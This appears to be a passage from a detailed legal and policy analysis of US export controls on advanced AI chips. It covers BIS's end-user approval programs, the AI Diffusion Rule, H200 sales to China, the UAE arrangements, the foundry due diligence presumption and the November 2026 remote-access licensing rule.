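The strongest reason to investigate ownership may be the license requirement. As BIS first wrote the headquarters test, a seller outside the listed countries needed a license only if it had knowledge of the buyer's headquarters or parent. BIS later moved the test for the most powerful chips to section 742.6, where requirements generally depend on the item and its destination, regardless of what the seller knows. In May 2026, BIS cited section 742.6 and did not mention knowledge. If knowledge is not required, a seller who shipped H100s to a Frankfurt company without finding its parent in Shenzhen would have broken the rule even after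 a reasonable search.

A seller could reply that BIS described this as the requirement it introduced in 2023, which did depend on knowledge. That argument is reasonable, but a server maker would take a considerable risk by relying on it. Under either reading, the safest course is to identify the ultimate parent before shipping, or to apply for a license if that is impossible.

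## When does the government vet the buyer itself?

A seller that can't identify a buyer's ultimate parent can apply for a license and leave the decision to officials, who may know more about the buyer. But a license normally covers particular sales, and a data center operator may order chips from several suppliers over several years. Officials can instead vet the buyer once and let it receive chips without a license for each order. They can also examine a buyer during a license application much more closely than most sellers would. The United States has tried both methods for AI hardware since 2024.

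### Pre-approved data centers

BIS ran a "validated end-user" program that let approved companies in China and India receive specified goods without individual licenses. In 2024, the program covered memory chip factories that Samsung and SK hynix owned in China. That October, BIS opened the program to data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An operator could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a license, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), unless the country was in Group D:5.

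Applicants had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. They also had to explain how much computing power their end uses required and, if they rented out chips, how they would identify tenants and control their access. BIS asked about any business with military organizations or companies on the Entity List, and requested a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of the data center. The applicant's government had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use.

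An operator would probably not give a server maker a list of its potential customers, since the server maker may also supply the operator's competitors. The operator would find it much harder to refuse a government that can stop every American supplier from selling to it.

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decided on the applications. They could attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power an operator provided to companies from countries of concern. Every six months, an approved operator had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them, and how each current customer was using its share. It also had to let American officials inspect the site. These duties resembled a bank's continuing duty to monitor its clients, and BIS imposed no similar duties on chip sellers. Before the first shipment, the seller had to get a written certification from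 the operator. It also had to tell the operator which goods the approval covered.

BIS expected only ten applications to its data center program. That might have been enough for a market in which a few operators build the largest data centers, but sellers would still have had to vet all other buyers themselves. BIS abolished the program in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

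The Biden administration tried to extend advance approval to most of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS would have required a license for advanced chips everywhere, then used exceptions and company approvals to decide who had to apply. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
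|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 low-risk destinations | Generally unrestricted |
| 2 | All others | Approval up to a limit |
| 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China | Effectively prohibited |

The limit for each country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's limit by reaching an agreement with the United States.

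BIS also planned two kinds of company approval, outlined in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries could have become a "universal" validated end user and built data centers around the world under a single authorization. A "national" validated end user could have built them only in specified locations. Neither could have built them in an arms-embargoed country.

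Small buyers would not have needed approval. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each final recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The Warsaw reseller's customer could have received two orders of 100 servers in a year and stayed below the limit.

BIS would therefore have vetted the large buyers and left the small ones to sellers. But a smuggler could have posed as several small buyers. Ten front companies could together have received about 17,000 H100s a year, and a seller dealing with one of them would have seen only an ordinary order.

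According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the administration wanted to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The country limits served that goal and had little to do with a buyer's honesty, so a trustworthy company in the middle tier could have been turned away because its country had used up its allowance.

This was the main complaint of the rule's opponents. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on the United States for AI. Nvidia and AMD argued that some countries might turn to China, and the European Commission objected to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Other AI companies supported the rule. The opponents were right that it would have penalized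 some honest buyers, but a system that approves every convincing applicant has no protection against applicants who lie.

BIS suspended the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that the Trump administration planned to negotiate chip access country by country instead. The rule still remained in the regulations, and companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to examine how BIS had suspended the rule.

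The Commerce Department drafted a replacement in early 2026 that would have increased scrutiny with the size of the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes faster approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors and on-site inspections for larger installations. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March.

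BIS finally removed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and stated that the rule "has never been enforced". This was true of the new worldwide requirement, but BIS had continued to enforce the part that matched its older controls. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept a license exception for companies that develop or manufacture the chips.

### H200-class chips for China

The Diffusion Rule would have kept advanced chips out of China almost entirely. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, and AMD's comparable MI325X. The government would get 25 percent of the sales, according to Pillsbury. In January 2026, BIS moved these sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

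The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is within the TPP limit, while the newer B300 is far above it. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the chips would then incur a 25 percent import tariff, which appears to be how the government collects its share.

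Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay orders in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also show that the total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau is no more than 50 percent of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. A distributor is unlikely to know the American total, so it may need the chip designer's figures. The cap doesn't determine which Chinese companies get the chips.

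An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export. The laboratory must be an American company with no financial interest in the sale, and it can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds don't exceed what the exporter declared. The test is a good check on the product because BIS doesn't have to rely on a datasheet, but it doesn't assess the buyer.

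To vet a buyer, BIS relies on information the exporter gathers from it. The exporter must describe the site's physical security and give BIS the buyer's own know-your-customer procedures, which have to prevent military users, weapons programs and listed parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also name any intended cloud customers located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or with a parent there. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that it won't give forbidden parties access to algorithms trained on the chips. The buyer also can't pass trained model weights to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

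Exporters to China now have to confirm that a sale is not for a military use or user, and Chinese buyers have to do the same for their tenants. But BIS argued in 2023 that military-civil fusion made purely civilian sales in China hard to identify, and it did not revisit that argument when it changed the policy.

BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate. Officials can also refuse any application, and they learn the names of the intended remote users beforehand, which they would not have learned if a Chinese company had rented chips in Malaysia. But after the chips arrive, American officials can inspect them only with China's cooperation, which China often withheld in the 1990s.

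### Approved buyers in the UAE

The UAE arrangement is closer to the 2024 program. In July 2026, BIS moved the country into a more favorable group, as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains. That alone would have ended the license requirement BIS was enforcing for advanced chips there. BIS kept the requirement except for sales in which the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

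The list covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, are approved until April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their approval.

Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no formal role, although both helped decide applications under the 2024 program. Officials consider an applicant's compliance record, but the rule does not require the customer lists and twice-yearly reports that BIS required of data centers in 2024.

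Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises sellers to confirm that every end user has the right approval and to continue their usual checks on parties and end uses. BIS added an address column to help sellers recognize approved companies, but left it blank for G42 and Core42. Approval does not override the end-use rules in Part 744 of the EAR, which include BIS's November 2026 control on rented computing power. Even an approved company can therefore need a license if it rents too much computing power to restricted-country companies.

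### Should officials or sellers judge the buyer?

Officials can combine intelligence with applications from several suppliers, and they can demand a data center's customer list. In 1998 and 1999, they objected to about 11 percent of the computer sales that sellers had considered acceptable. But a salesperson may hear about a warehouse in Shenzhen long before any official does. Advance approval could make that salesperson less likely to ask questions, because a buyer on a government list looks safe. The seller's continuing legal duties reduce this risk but probably don't eliminate it.

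Even a 30-day wait for approval is long for a small order, but it is short compared with the time it takes to build a data center, and an approved buyer doesn't have to wait again. Operators most need confidence that the approval will last. BIS abolished the 2024 data center program after about two years, and withdrew older approvals in its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* in 2025. Officials need to be able to withdraw approval from a buyer that breaks its promises, but frequent policy changes also penalize buyers that comply.

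It is hard to measure how much work an application takes. BIS estimated that a request under the 2024 program would take 29.4 minutes to submit, which can't have included writing the security plans. Large companies can handle this work more easily than small ones, which may help explain why the American companies on the UAE list are all very large. But if each seller does its own vetting, a buyer with five suppliers may go through much the same checks five times. Official vetting therefore makes most sense for large data centers, where there are few applicants and each one matters a lot.

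A license also gives an honest seller more certainty about liability. If the seller discloses a doubtful fact and officials approve the sale, they can hardly accuse the seller later of ignoring that fact. But the seller is still responsible for the accuracy of its application and for obeying the license's conditions. Under the H200 rule, it must also vouch for matters that only the buyer can observe, such as who uses the chips remotely, so the government's review reduces the seller's burden less than it may seem.

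The strongest objection is that officials may approve a buyer for reasons unrelated to the risk of diversion. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by the country's military support and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also promised favorable review of license applications for the Emirati company MGX, which is not on the approved list. Tom's Hardware reports that licenses for Saudi Arabia and the UAE required them to invest as much in the United States as they spend on AI infrastructure at home. The US government also earns money when it approves a sale to China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes a growing use of export controls as a foreign policy tool.

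Export controls can lawfully serve foreign policy, and elected officials have a better claim than a chip company to decide which countries get scarce computing power. A close ally may also be more willing to admit inspectors and punish smugglers. But an approval based on investment or diplomacy is weaker evidence that the buyer will keep its chips. The UAE list gives only the companies' names and what they may receive. BIS could make its approvals more informative by publishing its assessment of each buyer's diversion risk separately from its other reasons, at least where this would not expose intelligence.

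## What must a chip factory find out about the company whose chips it makes?

A company that can't buy an advanced chip can try to design one and pay a foundry to make it. National Law Review lists this as one of three ways a Chinese company could get advanced computing power before November 2026, along with renting it and diverting chips through another country.

A server maker knows its own product and mainly has to learn about the buyer, but a foundry may not know exactly what it is selling, because the customer designed the chip. According to BIS, contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design files, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. If the customer is a front, the foundry can be wrong about both the chip and the company that wants it.

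### TSMC-made chips in a Huawei processor

The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Reuters reported that TSMC had notified the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor.

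It is well established that TSMC made the chip and that Huawei ended up with it. The claim that Sophgo supplied Huawei is based on the reported match, and Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, which reflects an official judgment about risk and is much easier to reach than a court finding.

*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the case as an example of Chinese firms using shell companies and intermediary designers to evade restrictions. Asking such a customer more questions may not help much, since a company willing to act as a front will probably also lie about the chip.

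Red flag 19, which BIS added in October 2023, already required foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into something more powerful.

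### The presumption

In January 2025, BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule, which companies had to follow from January 31. A foundry first checks whether it made the chip with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The foundry knows this because it runs the process. If the chip meets either condition and is a logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to memory), the foundry must presume that it falls under entry 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. A packager must presume the same. Because the presumption covers data center use, a customer cannot avoid it by saying that a less powerful chip is for cars.

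BIS allowed three ways to overcome it:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized", which are two kinds of status under the rule.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished part has fewer transistors than a set limit.
- A packager on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

If none of these applies, the foundry or packager must treat the chip as a controlled data center chip and get any license that such a chip requires.

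The transistor limit is 30 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028. BIS considers a chip below these limits "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors on each die, or piece of silicon, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. The limit applies to the total for the package. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 300 square millimeters counts as 27 billion, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion, which is above it. A foundry that ships its dies elsewhere for packaging does not see how they are combined, so BIS accepts a count only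 from the company that does the packaging, and only if BIS trusts that company.

Because Nvidia is an approved designer, TSMC can rely on Nvidia's own classification of each design. Approval does not exempt a chip from control, and Nvidia's H100 is still a 3A090.a chip.

### Approved and authorized designers

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Sony. It also approved 24 packagers. The agencies that review applications consider a company's compliance record, its ownership, its history of buying advanced chips, and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country can't apply, because BIS thinks they could face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

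Authorized status was meant for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. To qualify, a designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly American allies. It could not be located in a restricted country or owned by a company based in one, and it had to agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

Each quarter, the foundry reports the name, address and contact person of every authorized designer for which it made chips that are, or that it must presume to be, 3A090.a chips. It also reports the products and quantities sold and submits a know-your-customer form. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on government screening lists, and whether anything else about the order looks wrong, such as an apparent overpayment. An unresolved "yes" on the form is a red flag that the foundry must investigate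 before going ahead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to tighten authorized status on April 13, 2026. After that date, a designer would have been authorized only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Less than a week before the deadline, BIS moved it to December 31, 2026. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS explained that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more applications, which are submitted as requests for advisory opinions, and 20 more approved designers.

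A designer that applies on the last day of 2026 will keep its temporary status until late June 2027. If BIS has not approved the designer by then, its foundry will have to rely on a transistor count or apply for a license.

### The November 2026 changes

Under BIS's November 2026 rule, a foundry or packager can no longer use the transistor-count options for a designer located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries where the rule introduced a license requirement for advanced chips. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. National Law Review advises foundries to screen their customers again for both location and parentage.

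| Where the designer and its ultimate parent are based | What can overcome the presumption now |
|---|---|
| Taiwan or Country Groups A:1 and A:5 | Approved status, authorized status or a transistor count |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, or a D:1 or D:4 country that is in none of the other groups named here | Approved status |
| Macau or Country Group D:5, including China | Nothing, so the foundry needs a license |

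Chinese designers are affected most. In early 2025, CSIS advised them to move their packaging to approved companies outside China, which could attest that the chips were below the limit. BIS no longer allows this. Even a Chinese-designed television chip with a few billion transistors appears to need a license if a foreign foundry makes it with a 16-nanometer process and American technology.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a license. Chinese designers would mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes. TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply where they applied.

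BIS also added a license requirement for any 3A090.a chip made on an advanced process if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the foundry or packager sends it. This closed a gap in the January 2025 rule, which had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. BIS never enforced that requirement, and without it, a foundry that could not overcome the presumption probably still needed no license to ship the chip to an ordinary customer in Germany.

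This is a particular problem for Israel, which has many chip designers. An Israeli company can't be authorized because Israel is outside the groups of countries that qualify. Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. None of the 33 companies on the original approved list has its headquarters in Israel. Designers of advanced chips in any other country outside Taiwan and Groups A:1 and A:5 face the same problem. They have no temporary status while BIS considers their applications.

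### Doubt now counts against the seller

Under the ordinary guidance, a seller who sees no red flag can accept what the customer says. A foundry making an advanced chip must instead assume that the chip is controlled, even if nothing looks wrong, and BIS says that the customer's own statement is not enough to show otherwise. The foundry's state of mind doesn't matter at this stage, so an honest belief that the chip was for phones is not a defense.

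The foundry also can't overcome the presumption just by investigating more thoroughly. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan visits a designer in Singapore, examines the whole design, packages the chip itself, and is certain that the chip has five billion transistors and will go into cameras. Unless BIS has approved the designer, the foundry must still presume that the chip is a data center chip.

Putting the burden on foundries makes more sense than putting it on every exporter. Only a few companies can make these chips, each order is large, and a deceived foundry can supply a restricted company with many processors before anyone takes one apart. A presumption also gives the customer a reason to provide evidence, because the order may stop without it. The disadvantage is that the system relies heavily on BIS's lists. A foundry has less reason to doubt an approved designer that misreports its chips,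 although BIS still expects foundries to keep checking approved customers.

### Objections from industry

The most common complaint is that the presumption covers far too many chips. CSIS pointed out in 2025 that a foundry could be unable to export a chip well below the performance limits only because nobody BIS trusted would vouch for it. An unnamed source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* similarly objected that the November rule affected chips for smartphones, self-driving cars and consumer electronics. That article relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), TSMC has not confirmed this.

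Some of the coverage exaggerates the change. The presumption has applied to 16- and 14-nanometer chips since January 2025, but designers of most consumer products could once rebut it easily with a transistor count. Apple, for example, says the A17 Pro, its 2023 phone processor, has 19 billion transistors. Designers in the United States, Taiwan and most allied countries can still use a count.

The objection is hard to answer on technical grounds when the designer is based elsewhere. BIS itself said in 2025 that chips below the limit were very unlikely to be advanced AI chips, and an approved packager's count should be just as reliable for a designer in Singapore. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia that divides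 an AI processor into chips below the limit and has them made in South Korea or Taiwan. A limit that applies to each package is vulnerable to this. But BIS also justifies the change more broadly, as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced foundries elsewhere, which goes well beyond finding out whether a particular chip is controlled.

Small designers seem likely to bear much of the burden. 이 reports that the transistor-count options were used mainly by small and medium-sized companies without approved status, and that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean. A start-up can apply for approval if it has credible plans to design chips, but it lacks the long history of buying advanced chips that BIS considered when it drew up the first list.

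Foundries also complain about the work the rule requires. CSIS noted that they must collect, check and report information from designers, and doubted whether BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule. BIS had already called the reporting burden "minimal" because few foundries make these chips, and said that most of their revenue came from places whose designers could avoid a license. It also said the rule responded to requests from companies, many of which wanted clearer guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the limits.

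That was a fair description of the January 2025 rule, which gave foundries a simple number to check. The November 2026 changes are harder to defend as a convenience for industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) had already raised questions about specific foundry provisions in March 2025. BIS's April 2026 extension changed only the dates, not the thresholds. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the November rule, but BIS put it into effect three days after releasing it, so foundries had to start holding back orders before they could object.

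## What must a seller know about the people who rent the chips?

Since November 19, 2026, companies that sell advanced chips have had to find out who will rent them. On that date, BIS's remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. That section requires a license to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted-country companies.

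Previously, a Beijing company that could not buy H100s could rent them. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced chips in the early 2020s, as companies built data centers there to sell computing power to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security worries that restricted-country companies will use this computing power to train or run models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks.

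The requirement applies in every foreign country, including close allies, and no license exception covers it. BIS reviews applications case by case. Sellers should screen for more than Chinese companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, including Cambodia and Nicaragua, while National Law Review counts 22.

### How much hardware the threshold represents

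BIS did not translate 12,000,000 TPP into hardware, so National Law Review did its own arithmetic:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
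| GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer receive more than twice as much each year without a license. The threshold is also low compared with the computing power needed to train the largest models. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights started at 10^26 training operations, and 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform that many, even at their theoretical peak speed. But running a finished model or adapting an existing one takes much less computing power, and BIS wants to limit those activities too.

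The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted-country companies can use, not the size of the seller's order. A server maker could need a license to ship a single server to a data center that already rents 800 H100s to a company in Beijing. Under BIS's wording, this seems true even if the new server is for a local hospital.

TPP measures how fast chips work, and BIS set no minimum rental period, so the length of a rental does not appear to affect whether a customer exceeds the threshold. A company that rents 800 H100s for one day appears to exceed it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second company gets more than 300 times as much computing done.

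### Two linked sites

BIS counts computing power at one data center or across "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

Suppose an operator has one data center in Norway and another in Finland. A Beijing company rents 60 eight-chip H100 servers in Norway and 40 in Finland:

- Norway: 60 × 8 × 15,832 = 7,599,360 TPP
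- Finland: 40 × 8 × 15,832 = 5,066,240 TPP
- Together: 12,665,600 TPP

Neither site exceeds the threshold alone. If the operator shifts the Beijing company's work between them according to demand and keeps copies of its data at both, the sites are linked, and a server maker that knows about these arrangements needs a license to ship to either one. If the sites share only an owner, they are probably not linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they rent to restricted-country companies separate from the rest.

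The outcome is less clear if the Beijing company rents only the Norwegian servers and an unrelated Shanghai company rents the Finnish ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS did not clearly resolve whether to add together the computing power rented by separate customers. BIS's summaries refer to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Katten advises operators to track computing power by customer group, whereas Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects they will have to measure it across all their customers.

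Adding the customers together is safer. Otherwise an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a license, which would largely defeat BIS's purpose.

### The customer's customers

BIS also counts computing power that reaches a restricted-country company through someone else. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS says in the preamble that this includes renting to a customer that trains AI models for such a company, helps train them, or provides models to it.

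If a Paris AI developer with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and uses them to train a model for a firm in Shenzhen, the rental is above the threshold, and a seller that knows about the arrangement needs a license to supply the data center, whatever the model is for. Under the May 2025 guidance, a seller needed a license in that situation only if it also knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

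The reference to providing models is the most troublesome part. Read literally, it could include a developer that sells an ordinary chatbot subscription to a Chinese retailer. BIS probably didn't mean to count all 1,000 H100s because of one subscriber, but it is unclear how much of the developer's computing power an operator should count.

An operator can't answer such questions from its billing records, which show only who pays. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to amend their contracts to get information about what their customers do for others. Katten recommends terms that forbid restricted use and resale and let the operator audit customers and suspend service.

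### What the seller must get from the data center

BIS explains in Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge. BIS expects the seller to obtain "sufficient information" about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and to be able to give BIS that information. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers.

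The ownership question covers more customers than the license requirement does. Suppose a Singapore company that is 20 percent owned by a Shanghai investment fund rents 1,000 H100s. If the company's headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, ownership alone doesn't make the rental count toward the threshold, but the data center should still have found out about the fund. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", so if a Chinese parent had recently sold most of its shares in a customer, the data center would have reason to ask who still controls that customer.

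Some legal advice does not make this distinction clear. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that are located in a restricted country or are owned or controlled by its residents. That description would include a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary. The wording that National Law Review quotes is narrower and depends on headquarters.

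If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller then needs a license unless it resolves the red flag before shipping. This is a substantial change from BIS's general guidance, under which a seller that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag only risks BIS concluding that it had knowledge. A seller that honestly estimated a one-in-three chance of a forbidden use could once have argued that this was not a high probability, but it would now struggle to make that argument about a data center that refused to discuss its customers.

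The presumption is less rigid than the one BIS applies to foundries, because a seller can overcome it by investigating. In some cases, the seller might not need the data center's cooperation. A building with room for only 50 eight-chip H100 servers, and no linked sites, has about 6.3 million TPP in total, so it can't provide 12 million to anyone. A seller might also get confirmation directly from a well-known company that has leased the whole site.

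Many operators may not want to give a supplier their customer lists. Note 3 refers to information about the operator's checks, so an operator might instead describe its procedures and provide a signed statement of the results, without naming customers. BIS has not made clear whether that would be enough. National Law Review reads the note more strictly, as requiring the seller to collect the operator's customer screening itself.

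Still, BIS has directed the question to the operator, the company best able to answer it. The operator signs the contracts and meters the usage, and it has a strong incentive to cooperate if it wants more chips. But the seller sees only what the operator sends, so it could have trouble telling a well-prepared false file from a true one.

### After the chips arrive

The seller's duty depends on what it knows when it ships. If a data center passes every check and a year later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes it needs a license. That can be an owner or operator that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

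According to Jones Day, a seller that ships without a license must warn the recipient in writing that using the chips to provide more than the threshold to restricted-country companies will require a license, and that the company using or transferring them for this purpose must get it. The notice takes the seller little effort and makes it hard for an operator to claim later that it had never heard of the rule. If the operator orders more chips, the seller must also consider what has changed since the last order.

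BIS also restricts the resale of foreign-made servers that contain American chips. If anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the forbidden use, the reseller can't rely on the usual allowance for products with little controlled American content.

Data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027, and emphasizes that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for one. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, which would leave it only four weeks to clear up any confusion before the deadline.

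BIS applies the deadline to data centers providing a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define the phrase, although WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS also doesn't identify which prohibition an operator would violate by continuing as before. It warns only that the operator may "face future export restrictions". An operator with no plans to buy more chips might accept that risk, but one that needs new servers, spare parts or repairs from American suppliers probably can't.

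BIS does not appear to have published guidance on these questions by early December 2026. On December 3, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still explained the rule by quoting its text and BIS's announcement.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

A license is not required if a data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which BIS defines as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A Chinese online retailer could, for instance, rent 2,000 H100s in Norway to choose which shoes to show its customers. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS, including who the customer is, how much computing power is provided and what checks the seller made.

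The exclusion does not cover a system that generates text, images, software or other new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets it as ruling out any recommender that incorporates a generative model. If the shopping app also generated product descriptions, it would lose the exclusion. The same H100s can run both recommenders and generative models, so an operator would have to know what its tenant is running as well as who the tenant is.

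BIS also contradicted itself about whether the exclusion lasts. In its summary of the rule, BIS states that the license requirement will not apply to recommender systems. But Katten found that elsewhere in the preamble, BIS allows operators serving these systems to continue for 90 days and then requires a license. Nothing in the definition makes the exclusion temporary, so the 90-day passage may be a drafting error. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

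### Five countries where the destination is enough

Sellers must also get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will rent them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptably high. It reviews applications case by case and, according to Katten, looks at each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS.

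The license requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must instead report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company still needs a license if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted-country companies.

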